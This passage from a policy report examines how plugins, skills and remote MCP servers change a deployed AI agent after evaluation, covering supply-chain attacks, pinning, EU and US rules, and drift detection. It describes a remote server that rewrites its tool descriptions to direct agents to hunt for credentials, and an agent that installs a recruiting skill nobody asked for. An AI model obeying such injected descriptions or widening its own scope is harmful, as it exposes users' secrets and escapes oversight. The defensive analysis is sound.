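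FutureSearch also found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency would have accepted a malicious version. The analysis doesn't cover packages that rely on LiteLLM indirectly, so the number of exposed packages was higher. A reviewer could have read every line of the FutureSearch MCP server's own code that morning without finding anything wrong.

### Remote servers that change without a new version

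Microsoft reviews and signs a short file that contains an Outlook add-in's web address and permissions, and Outlook loads whatever is at that address each time someone opens the add-in. Microsoft signed the file for AgreeTo, a tool for scheduling meetings, in December 2022. The developer later abandoned the project, and the address became available for anyone to claim.

Koi reported in February 2026 that an attacker had taken over the AgreeTo add-in in Microsoft's store and used it to show a fake Microsoft login page. More than 4,000 people had given away their login details. The add-in still had permission to read and change its users' email, although the attacker doesn't seem to have used that permission. Koi doesn't say when the takeover happened, so it isn't clear how long the attack went unnoticed. Google had removed AgreeTo's dead Chrome extension in February 2025, but the add-in stayed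 in Microsoft's store. Koi reported the attack to Microsoft and notified victims where it could.

Remote MCP servers can change in the same way. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes one that offered to format and summarize text. After three ordinary tool calls, it changed its tool descriptions to tell the agent to look for passwords and other credentials. Nobody published a new version, and a reviewer who tried each of its two tools once would have seen only harmless descriptions. In August 2026, a single account made 23 requests to add the server or related files to other people's projects. None of the projects had accepted when Pillar, the security company where Fogel works, reviewed them. This is good evidence that someone tried the method, but not that it has harmed anyone.

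### How quickly a tested configuration expires

If a plugin changes materially $\lambda$ times a year, at random moments, the chance that it hasn't changed after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. A material change is one that could alter the result the evaluators care about. For $n$ plugins that change independently, the chance that none has changed is

$$P(t) = \left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^n = e^{-n\lambda t}.$$

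Suppose the firm's copy of Codex has 20 plugins and each changes materially once every two years, so $\lambda = 0.5$. The half-life, after which the configuration has an even chance of still being intact, is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{n\lambda} = \frac{0.693}{20 \times 0.5} \approx 0.069 \text{ years} \approx 25 \text{ days}.$$

After 90 days, the chance that the firm is still running the configuration it tested has fallen to 8.5%. If the firm repeated its evaluation every three months, it would be running the configuration it last tested about 37% of the time.

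The half-life depends heavily on both numbers:

| Number of plugins | One material change every two years | Two a year | One a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 days | 25 days | 4 days |
| 20 | 25 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| 50 | 10 days | 2.5 days | 10 hours |

The formula makes several assumptions, and some matter more than others.

The half-life depends only on the sum of the plugins' rates of change, so the plugins don't all have to change at the same rate. If 18 plugins never changed and the other two changed five times a year each, the half-life would still be 25 days. But the firm's best response would be different, because it could solve most of the problem by freezing or removing those two.

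Real developers sometimes change plugins on a schedule rather than at random, but with this many plugins, that barely affects the half-life. If each plugin changed exactly every two years, and the evaluation fell at a random point in each cycle, the half-life would also be about 25 days.

Plugins that share a publisher or a dependency often change together, so their changes are not independent. If one publisher always updated 10 of the 20 plugins at once, there would be only 11 independent sources of change, and the half-life would rise to 46 days. Bursts of changes also lengthen the half-life, because only the first change in a burst ends the intact period.

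The formula assumes that everything else stays the same, so it leaves out new plugins, changes to the model or harness, and whatever accumulates in memory. All of these shorten how long a test describes the running agent.

Real release data would probably change the answer a lot. Releasealert.dev counts 473 releases in the repository that contains the Amazon Q extension and other AWS tools, an average of one every five and a half days, or about 66 a year. If every release were material, this repository alone would give a half-life of less than four days. Twenty plugins with the same release rate would together give the same half-life if one release in 20 were material. The rate of one material change every two years would be right only if about one release in 133 were material.

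Release counts alone aren't enough to determine which of these is closest. That would require comparing successive versions, ideally by running the same tasks with each. Release counts can also undercount changes, since an abandoned add-in such as AgreeTo has no releases but can still change completely. The 25-day figure is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for real agents.

### What version pinning prevents

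Pinning a package means setting the installer to use one exact version of it. A lock file pins all of a program's dependencies and can record a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short string calculated from the file's contents, so the installer can detect when someone has replaced the file.

For software that runs on the user's own machine, pinning reduces $\lambda$ to nearly zero until the user chooses to update. If the firm pinned ten of its 20 plugins, the half-life would double to about 51 days. Pinning protects against updates from a new owner or a stolen account as well as ordinary updates, because it doesn't depend on who publishes the next version.

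The LiteLLM attack shows the benefit of pinning fairly clearly. FutureSearch found that 283 of the dependent packages (12%) either specified a safe version or excluded the malicious ones. Projects with an existing lock file were also safe if they didn't regenerate it during the 46-minute attack. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, had pinned dependencies. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that customers running the image were unaffected.

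Pinning a plugin isn't enough if its dependencies can still change. A user who had pinned FutureSearch's MCP server but not its dependencies would still have received the malware. Some platforms also make pinning difficult. McConnell writes that the only way to stop Chrome from updating The Great Suspender was to install a copy from the source code. After its own incident, Cyberhaven planned to host its extension itself and let customers control when they received new versions.

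### Why pinning delays security fixes

Pinning a plugin to an approved version blocks good updates as well as bad ones. In 2026, researchers found that a malicious project folder could make Amazon Q run commands on a developer's computer. SC Media reports that AWS learned of the flaw on April 20 and released a fix on May 12, which most users received automatically. AWS published its public bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), on June 23. A firm that had pinned the old version and waited for the bulletin would have kept the flaw six weeks longer than a firm with automatic updates.

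The Great Suspender is a more extreme example. Because automatic updates were switched off, most installations stayed on the malicious version for months after a clean one came out.

A compromise is to install updates after a short delay. Anyone who waited three days would have avoided the bad releases of LiteLLM and Cyberhaven's extension, which were gone by then. The delay wouldn't have helped with iRecorder or The Great Suspender, where the problems went undetected or unaddressed for months. Waiting also works only because other people install new versions immediately and discover the problems. A sensible policy would exempt urgent security fixes, but then someone has to judge which updates qualify, and an attacker can label a malicious update as urgent.

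A security fix also changes the configuration that was evaluated. Delaying the fix to keep a test result valid would usually be a mistake, because a known flaw is a more certain danger than a small, unmeasured change in capability.

### What signed releases prove

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered the file since, but it doesn't show that the file is safe.

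Signing helps most when an attacker controls the channel that delivers a plugin but not the developer's key. The Cyberhaven attacker never obtained the company's signing keys, but this made no difference because the Chrome Web Store didn't let the company sign its extension. If Chrome had required that signature, access to the store account alone wouldn't have been enough to release a malicious update.

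A related method, trusted publishing, ties uploads to a project's official build process. Mozilla.ai uses it for a package that competes with LiteLLM and explains in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that a stolen developer account can't publish a release. FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. That is plausible but not certain, because LiteLLM believes the breach began with a security scanner that ran inside its build process, and the attackers might have found a way to publish through that process instead.

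Signatures don't help when the person or process that normally signs releases is the source of the problem:

| What changed the plugin | Exact pinning of the plugin and its dependencies | Checking the signature |
|---|---|---|
| An update by the same developer | Keeps the old version | Doesn't help, because the signature is genuine |
| Sale to a new owner | Keeps the old version | Doesn't help if the key is part of the sale |
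| A stolen store account | Keeps the old version | Helps if the key is stored separately |
| Malicious code in an official build | Keeps the old version | Doesn't help, because the build process signs the code |
| A changed dependency | Keeps the old version | Helps only if someone signs and checks the dependency too |
| A remote server | Doesn't keep the old behavior | Doesn't cover what the server returns later |

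Amazon Q 1.84.0 belongs in the fourth row because it was an official release that contained an attacker's code. OffSeq's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a summary of a later campaign, advises users not to treat badges for verified publishers or verified signatures as signs that a package is safe.

### Why remote servers need something else

When a plugin runs on a remote server, the user has no file to pin. Microsoft's signature on the AgreeTo add-in was still valid while the add-in was stealing passwords, because Microsoft had signed the server's address, not the content the server would return.

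Fogel suggests that the application running the agent record a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the definition changes. This would have caught the change in Deadbugz. It wouldn't catch a remote version of postmark-mcp, whose operator could start keeping copies of the emails it sends without changing the tool's definition. It also wouldn't detect that a search tool's operator had replaced the search engine behind it with a much better one, which a capability evaluator would want to know.

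FutureSearch responded to the LiteLLM attack by running its MCP server remotely instead of on users' machines. A bad dependency can no longer reach users' files directly, and the company has only one version to audit. But its users can no longer freeze the version they tested, so they depend on FutureSearch to tell them when the server changes.

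## When current rules require a new evaluation

Suppose someone publishes a skill that makes agents running on GPT-6 Astra much better at a dangerous laboratory task, and the firm's copy of Codex installs it. Several sets of rules cover changes to an AI system after release, and most of them make the model's developer responsible for retesting. In this case the developer is OpenAI, which didn't write or install the skill and may not know it exists.

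| Rules | Would the skill require a new evaluation? | Who would have to notice? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it seriously weakens the developer's argument that the model's risks are acceptable | The model's developer |
| EU rules on high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | Only if the agent does a job on the EU's high-risk list | Whoever makes the change, possibly the firm |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, unless the developer's own framework covers it | The model's developer |
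| Companies' own frameworks | Seldom directly, though a scheduled retest might pick it up | The model's developer |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, the threshold is more than $10^{25}$ operations of training computation. The Act is vague about what these developers must do, so independent experts wrote a code of practice with the details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers safety and security.

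The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Signing is voluntary, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Act itself is binding, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mainly on talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks aren't enough.

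Following the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards can provide a "presumption of conformity", though CSET wrote in 2025 that signatories to the Code would get one. The Commission hadn't yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

### Does the Code cover plugins?

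The safety chapter applies to developers of models, not of AI systems, but recital (b) extends risk assessment to the system around the model and to other software into which someone may integrate it, "as reasonably foreseeable". The glossary also treats versions of a model "with access to different tools" as versions of the same model, so Astra with a database connector is still the same model for the purposes of the Code.

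The European Commission takes a similar view in its published answers about the Act. The rules for models and systems apply to AI agents, which aren't a separate legal category. A model's use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

The Code also affects what developers must test before release. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to test a model with tools and software that match those people are expected to use with it. They must consider integrations planned for the model and any that the developer knows are already used with similar models. If a skill was popular with Astra's users, for example, OpenAI would have a reason to include it in tests of the next model. The Code is harder to apply to a skill that appears after release.

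### Lighter tests at trigger points

A trigger point is a condition, set in advance, that requires a new evaluation when met. Measure 1.2 of the Code requires developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at appropriate trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers may define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computation at the time of use, or affordances. For example, access to a new kind of tool could be a trigger point based on affordances.

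However, the developer chooses the trigger points and must describe and justify them in its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages the most serious risks. A developer that tested its model every three months, but never in response to a new tool, could still argue that it had followed Measure 1.2.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a more specific list. Its imaginary developer runs lighter tests at every doubling of effective computation, after each phase of further training, and "before granting the model new tools and other abilities", among other points. This list applies during development and covers tools that the developer grants, so it doesn't cover a skill that a user installs after release. A separate rule for released models calls for a full assessment after any material change in capabilities, propensities, configurations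 or affordances. METR wrote the document as a template and doesn't present it as a recommendation.

### What forces a new model report

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

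1. A condition has come true that the developer had named in the report as one that would invalidate its justification.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, more computation or "access to additional tools".
3. People use the model, or integrate it into AI systems, in materially different ways.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
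5. New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong, such as much better methods of evaluation.

The second example comes closest to naming plugins, but it doesn't obviously cover other people's tools, since developers mostly do further training themselves. The rest of the measure, however, supports a broad reading. The third example concerns integrations, which are often other companies' work. The measure also sets a special deadline for updates that result from "a deliberate change to a model", which would hardly be necessary if every ground for an update were a deliberate change by the developer. And under recital (i), readers should interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A skill made only of written instructions may not count as a tool, but it can still change capabilities materially, and the list of causes is only illustrative.

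"Materially" is the harder word to apply because the Code doesn't define it numerically. The same gain from a skill might be immaterial for a model far below a danger threshold but take a model just under the threshold past it. Materiality also depends on how the developer justified the release. If the justification rests largely on safeguards, as it must for Astra in cybersecurity, a plugin that made the model refuse fewer harmful requests could weaken that justification more than a plugin that made the model slightly better at finding security flaws.

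If the update is necessary, the developer has to repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. When a developer deliberately changes its model, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For example, if OpenAI itself added a powerful new tool to Astra, it would have to test the combination before release. For other changes, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. With the laboratory skill, that period wouldn't begin until OpenAI found out about the skill.

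There is also a fixed schedule. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. This has the advantage that nobody needs to notice a particular plugin first. But six months is a long time for an agent that collects plugins. With 20 plugins that each change materially once every two years, the chance that none has changed after six months is

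$$e^{-20 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = e^{-5} \approx 0.7\%.$$

The scheduled updates may also stop when a more capable model comes out. Once GPT-6.2 replaced Astra as OpenAI's most capable model, Astra's report probably no longer needed scheduled updates, even if OpenAI kept using Astra. The five grounds above would still apply.

Measure 4.1 of the Code does address improvements that nobody has noticed yet, by requiring a safety margin. The margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and the possibility that evaluators didn't bring out everything the model could do, but the measure doesn't specify how large it should be.

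### Who has to notice

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release and gather information about capabilities, propensities and affordances. A signatory that also provides a product built on its model must monitor the model as part of that product. OpenAI therefore has to monitor Astra inside Codex, but it doesn't have the same explicit duty for an agent that another company builds on Astra.

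The Code lists methods for developers to consider, such as collecting user feedback, analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy, and watching "software repositories, known malware, public forums, and/or social media for patterns of use". A developer could reasonably treat directories of skills as software repositories, but the Code doesn't require developers to search them or to run paired evaluations of the skills they find.

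For the laboratory skill to cause a retest, roughly the following would have to happen:

1. Someone at OpenAI learns that the skill exists.
2. They find out, probably by testing it, that it makes Astra much more capable.
3. OpenAI decides that the change is material and that it undermines the justification in Astra's model report.
4. OpenAI repeats the risk assessment, updates the report, and gives the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update.

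The first two steps are the most likely to fail, because a user who benefits from a powerful skill has no reason to report it. But if a skill worked so well that people talked about it publicly, OpenAI would probably hear of it fairly soon.

The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Evaluators could test these versions with third-party skills, but the Code doesn't require them to look at plugins either. A developer can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

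Commitment 8 requires developers to assign clear responsibility for managing systemic risk within the company. One way to meet it is to have an executive who supports and monitors this work without also running research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for the measure that defines these roles, because that measure most needs clarification. The roles are all at the developer, and the Code gives no corresponding duty to the author of a skill, the directory that lists it or the firm that installs it.

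The firm would also have trouble knowing when to report a problem. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and a customer with an unusual set of plugins would want to know them. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave sensitive parts out of the summary. CSET criticizes this limited disclosure because it reduces public scrutiny. It also means that the people who choose the plugins may never see the conditions their choices could create.

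### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The AI Act has a second set of rules, for AI systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Providers of these high-risk systems will have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Parliament, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in these areas, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

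A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a change meets this definition if the original assessment didn't foresee or plan for it, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, suggests that official guidance should list new outside tools, data sources and agent software, as well as revised system prompts, among the changes that might qualify. The AI Office was still preparing its guidance in June 2026.

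In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then also uses it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings. Together, these changes would probably be a substantial modification. Other cases are less clear, such as when the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one or the retailer only lowers the score that applicants need for the shortlist.

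A third party that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's obligations, since it is usually in the best position to know about the change. If a firm ran a high-risk system and added a plugin that affected the system's compliance, the firm might have to arrange the new assessment itself. EU guidance on product rules doesn't require it to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

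Codex is a general-purpose agent, so these rules may not apply to it. There is no original conformity assessment to compare it with. A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of a general-purpose one, for instance by using it to build a tool that filters job applications. But a plugin that only makes the agent more capable doesn't change its purpose, so the laboratory skill could greatly increase the risk of misuse without meeting this test.

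The rule is also harder to apply to agents that choose their own plugins. Suppose the firm asks Codex to "help with hiring", and the agent finds and installs a skill for ranking applicants. The agent may now be acting as a recruitment system, though nobody at the firm decided to build one. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behavior, and asks for guidance on who would be responsible.

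### SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

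As enacted in 2025, the law also requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer has to explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. The laboratory skill probably wouldn't trigger a report, because OpenAI wouldn't be releasing a modified model. The skill could trigger a new evaluation if OpenAI had promised one for such cases in its framework, so the law's effect depends largely on what companies have promised.

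Those promises have often been vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies have committed to on paper, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests.

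Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. This wording makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company should have retested its model. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might otherwise notice that a retest was overdue. Stelling and colleagues also argue that safeguards may need updating when the software around models improves, even if the models stay the same.

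Earlier versions of three frameworks show how differently companies have handled change after release:

- **Anthropic's** policy from May 2025 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation, or once six months' worth of further training and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.
- **OpenAI's** framework from April 2025 covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as major new features, if they meant that its earlier reports no longer reasonably applied.
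- **Google DeepMind's** first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective computation and after every three months of progress in further training.

Anthropic's six-month rule would have been the most useful for third-party plugins. It measured improvement by elapsed time, so nobody had to discover a particular skill before testing began. A retest would still have missed the skill unless the evaluators included it or something equally good. OpenAI's rule could trigger an evaluation sooner after a change that OpenAI made itself, but a skill in a public directory isn't a new feature of OpenAI's product. Companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

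### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different way of dealing with software that changes after approval. The maker of an AI medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing and testing each change, with the results it must achieve before release.
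3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control those risks.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a company might plan to retrain a program that reads X-rays so that it works with another type of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum accuracy. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

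The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. A plan that permitted "new tools" in general would let the provider avoid many later assessments but would reveal little about what the system might become.

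A developer could write a similar plan for an agent. It might allow read-only database connectors that pass a fixed set of tests, and require a full evaluation for any plugin that can run commands. Under an FDA-style plan, a significant change needs a review unless the plan already allows it, whereas the Code requires a full reassessment for a third party's plugin only once the developer has grounds to believe that it has undermined the safety case.

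The stricter approach works for medical devices partly because the maker controls the updates and the device has a defined medical purpose. An agent that can install any public skill has neither advantage. The approach would suit a company whose harness accepts only plugins from an approved list, though a remote server could still change after approval.

Approving each part separately can also miss problems in how the parts work together. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and two others use that estimate to advise on anesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds after the operation. The first system's maker retrains it on data from more recent patients, which improves its accuracy and stays within its approved plan. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and nobody has tested the other two systems with the new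 scores. The alarms could become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

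## Detecting that a deployed agent's capability has changed

Most of these rules take effect only after somebody notices a change. The firm that runs Codex may not know that its agent installed a slide-deck package, and it can only guess how much its plugins have changed what the agent can do. It has three sources of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of plugins and permissions | That the configuration has changed | How much the change matters, and anything behind a remote server |
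| Records of what agents do | New kinds of work, tools and mistakes | Abilities that nobody has used yet |
| The same test tasks, repeated | That performance on those tasks has moved | Other abilities, and small changes unless there are many runs |

### Inventories

An inventory lists each plugin's version, permissions and checksums, along with the model version, the harness version and the files in memory. The firm can compare it with the configuration that evaluators last tested to see at once whether the agent has gained a plugin, but the comparison doesn't show how much the plugin adds to the agent's capabilities.

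Many companies don't have a complete list of installed plugins. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory.

Canale and Soulis built a Windows program, Agent Detector, that searches a computer for unapproved agents. It combines several clues, such as connections to known AI services, programs that run commands, and configuration files. In a test with 12 small agents and 9 ordinary programs, it found every agent in most of its runs and flagged none of the ordinary programs. Simpler rules that checked only for a program with an encrypted connection and a command shell did worse, flagging all three programs that behaved exactly like agents but connected to a non-AI service.

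The researchers warn that this result overstates how well their detector works, because they scanned within seconds of starting each agent and had used some of the same cases to fix earlier errors. In harder cases, it missed an agent that had run for five seconds and exited, one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, and one inside Windows' built-in Linux environment. It detected an agent that connected only intermittently in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. The detector also reads configuration files only in the user's profile, so it misses MCP servers declared inside a project folder.

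### Agents on users' own machines

If an agent runs on the user's computer but relies on a hosted model, the model's provider receives the requests and whatever text the harness includes in them, but not the rest of the installed files. If the model also runs locally, no provider receives any traffic.

An employer can scan its own machines, and Agent Detector found a local model server in its test. But when a private individual downloads an open-weight model and adds skills to it at home, no provider or employer will have an inventory, usage records or test results. Evaluators can still get a reasonable idea of what such a person could achieve with published skills, though not with private ones, by testing the same model with the best public skills.

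### Records of what agents do

A developer with millions of users can look for changes across all of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Claude rated each call for risk and autonomy. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

The main limitation is that Anthropic can't reliably link separate API calls into one session, so it could miss a leak that passes from a database to slides to a website, where each call may look harmless alone. For privacy reasons, the analysis also leaves out kinds of activity with too few calls or customers, so one user with an unusually powerful skill wouldn't appear in it.

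Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic concludes that its models could already work more independently than users let them. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat while the number of users doubled, probably more because of the new users than because of any change in the model. Usage records therefore give only a lower bound on an agent's capability.

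Governments can monitor the supply of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, covers 177,436 tools collected from public MCP servers. The share of downloads for tools that take actions, such as editing files or sending email, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A financial regulator would want to know about this increase early, even though it is a change in affordances and not necessarily in capability.

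Downloads are a rough measure of use. They don't show whether an agent ever called the tools, and they leave out remote servers that need no download. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The study recorded each server's tools only once, so it can't detect later changes. About half of downloads now go to general-purpose tools, such as browser control, which reveal little about what the agent does with them. Stein suggests tracking published skills as well, since these are more specific, and notes that the method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them.

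### Checking the steps as well as the result

A firm can see much more in its own logs than a developer or government can from outside. Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026), in *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, describe tests at IBM for two company skills. One divides a company's revenue among its software applications according to how much computing each one uses. The researchers list four kinds of change that can break such a skill:

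- **Tool interfaces:** a monitoring service renames an input or changes what it covers.
- **The skill's instructions:** somebody shortens them or adds a rule.
- **The model:** a new version makes different choices where the instructions are vague.
- **The harness:** the company moves from Claude Code to Codex, for example.

Their tests compare the agent's final numbers with a separate calculation from the same live data. They also check which tools the agent called, with what inputs and in what order, and whether it stored the data correctly. Each test is a template that takes its expected values from the current data, so the suite still works when the revenue figures change.

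Of 240 runs across two harnesses and three models, 175 produced the right final numbers, but 162 of those (92.6%) failed at least one other check. This is good evidence that a correct answer doesn't mean the agent followed the intended procedure. An alarm triggered by any failed check would be useless, because it would go off almost every time. With 80 or 104 checks per run, a firm would do better to record how often each check fails and look for changes in those rates. Vo and colleagues compared configurations and didn't follow a skill through real updates, so how well the tests detect change over time is still unknown.

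Process checks can also flag an improvement as a fault. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent partly on how closely it follows an expected sequence of steps. If a new plugin let the agent reach the answer through a better sequence, that part of its score could fall.

### Performance that moved between releases

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a working paper from October, is the most detailed study of drift in a deployed agent. It follows Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026 and scored them on nine aspects, such as delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation.

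The average score hardly moved from month to month during five months of engineering, although the agent was improving. A second reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. Between May 9 and August 10, the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations, but the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, which hid most of the improvement. The original reviewer had scored part of every batch, which let Zhang and Esposito separate the two effects, and her scores alone show a clear upward trend.

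A single correction for strictness wouldn't have been enough, because the reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen but differed widely on whether a pause was too long. The new reviewer also flagged fewer critical failures, despite being stricter overall. The same problem arises when a language model does the scoring, since a new version of the model is in effect a new reviewer.

The firm's records show three releases to production in this period, on April 12, July 16 and July 29. The largest shift in the adjusted score came between May 21 and June 1, with no release since April 12. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, or the vendor may have updated a model without renaming it. The shift may also reflect a change in the candidates, since software roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the data can't separate these explanations.

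Zhang and Esposito estimate from the size of the unexplained movement that, after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as the one from its biggest release had happened. The estimate rests on only 14 batches, so the plausible range is one to 21 weeks. A half-life calculated from plugin updates would miss this kind of movement.

The study measured how reliably an agent did one job, not the most it could do. The improvement seems real, since interview-related support tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The study also found that fixed scoring forms can miss problems. In a test version of the agent, reviewers' overall impression dropped from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the nine detailed scores barely changed.

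### Testing the product people actually use

Fixed test tasks can reveal changes that no inventory records, if they run on the right system. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products. According to LeadDev, the company lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and limited how much the model could write between tool calls on April 16. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so symptoms varied.

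An evaluator who ran the same tasks in Claude Code every day might have caught the first change within days. Daily tests through the API would have shown no change, because the API was unaffected.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The paper describes a silent update by the provider as the only plausible explanation. That explanation is likely but hard to prove from outside the provider.

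For propensities, a simple measure is how often two versions respond differently to the same request. *RADE* (2026) defines it as

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering or refusing. The measure needs a baseline, because a model doesn't always agree with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different response on a second try 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A $D$ of 7% could therefore mean nothing at all. The measure also misses an answer that has become more capable or more dangerous, as long as it is still an answer.

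### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the firm's agent passes 34% of its test tasks, roughly the SkillsBench average without skills, and the firm wants to detect a rise to 50.5%, the average with them. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). For pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent runs in each condition is

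$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.474}{0.165^2} \approx 137,$$

or about 140 before the change and 140 after it. To detect a rise from 34% to only 39%, the firm would need about 1,450 runs in each condition, because the number grows with the square of how small the difference is.

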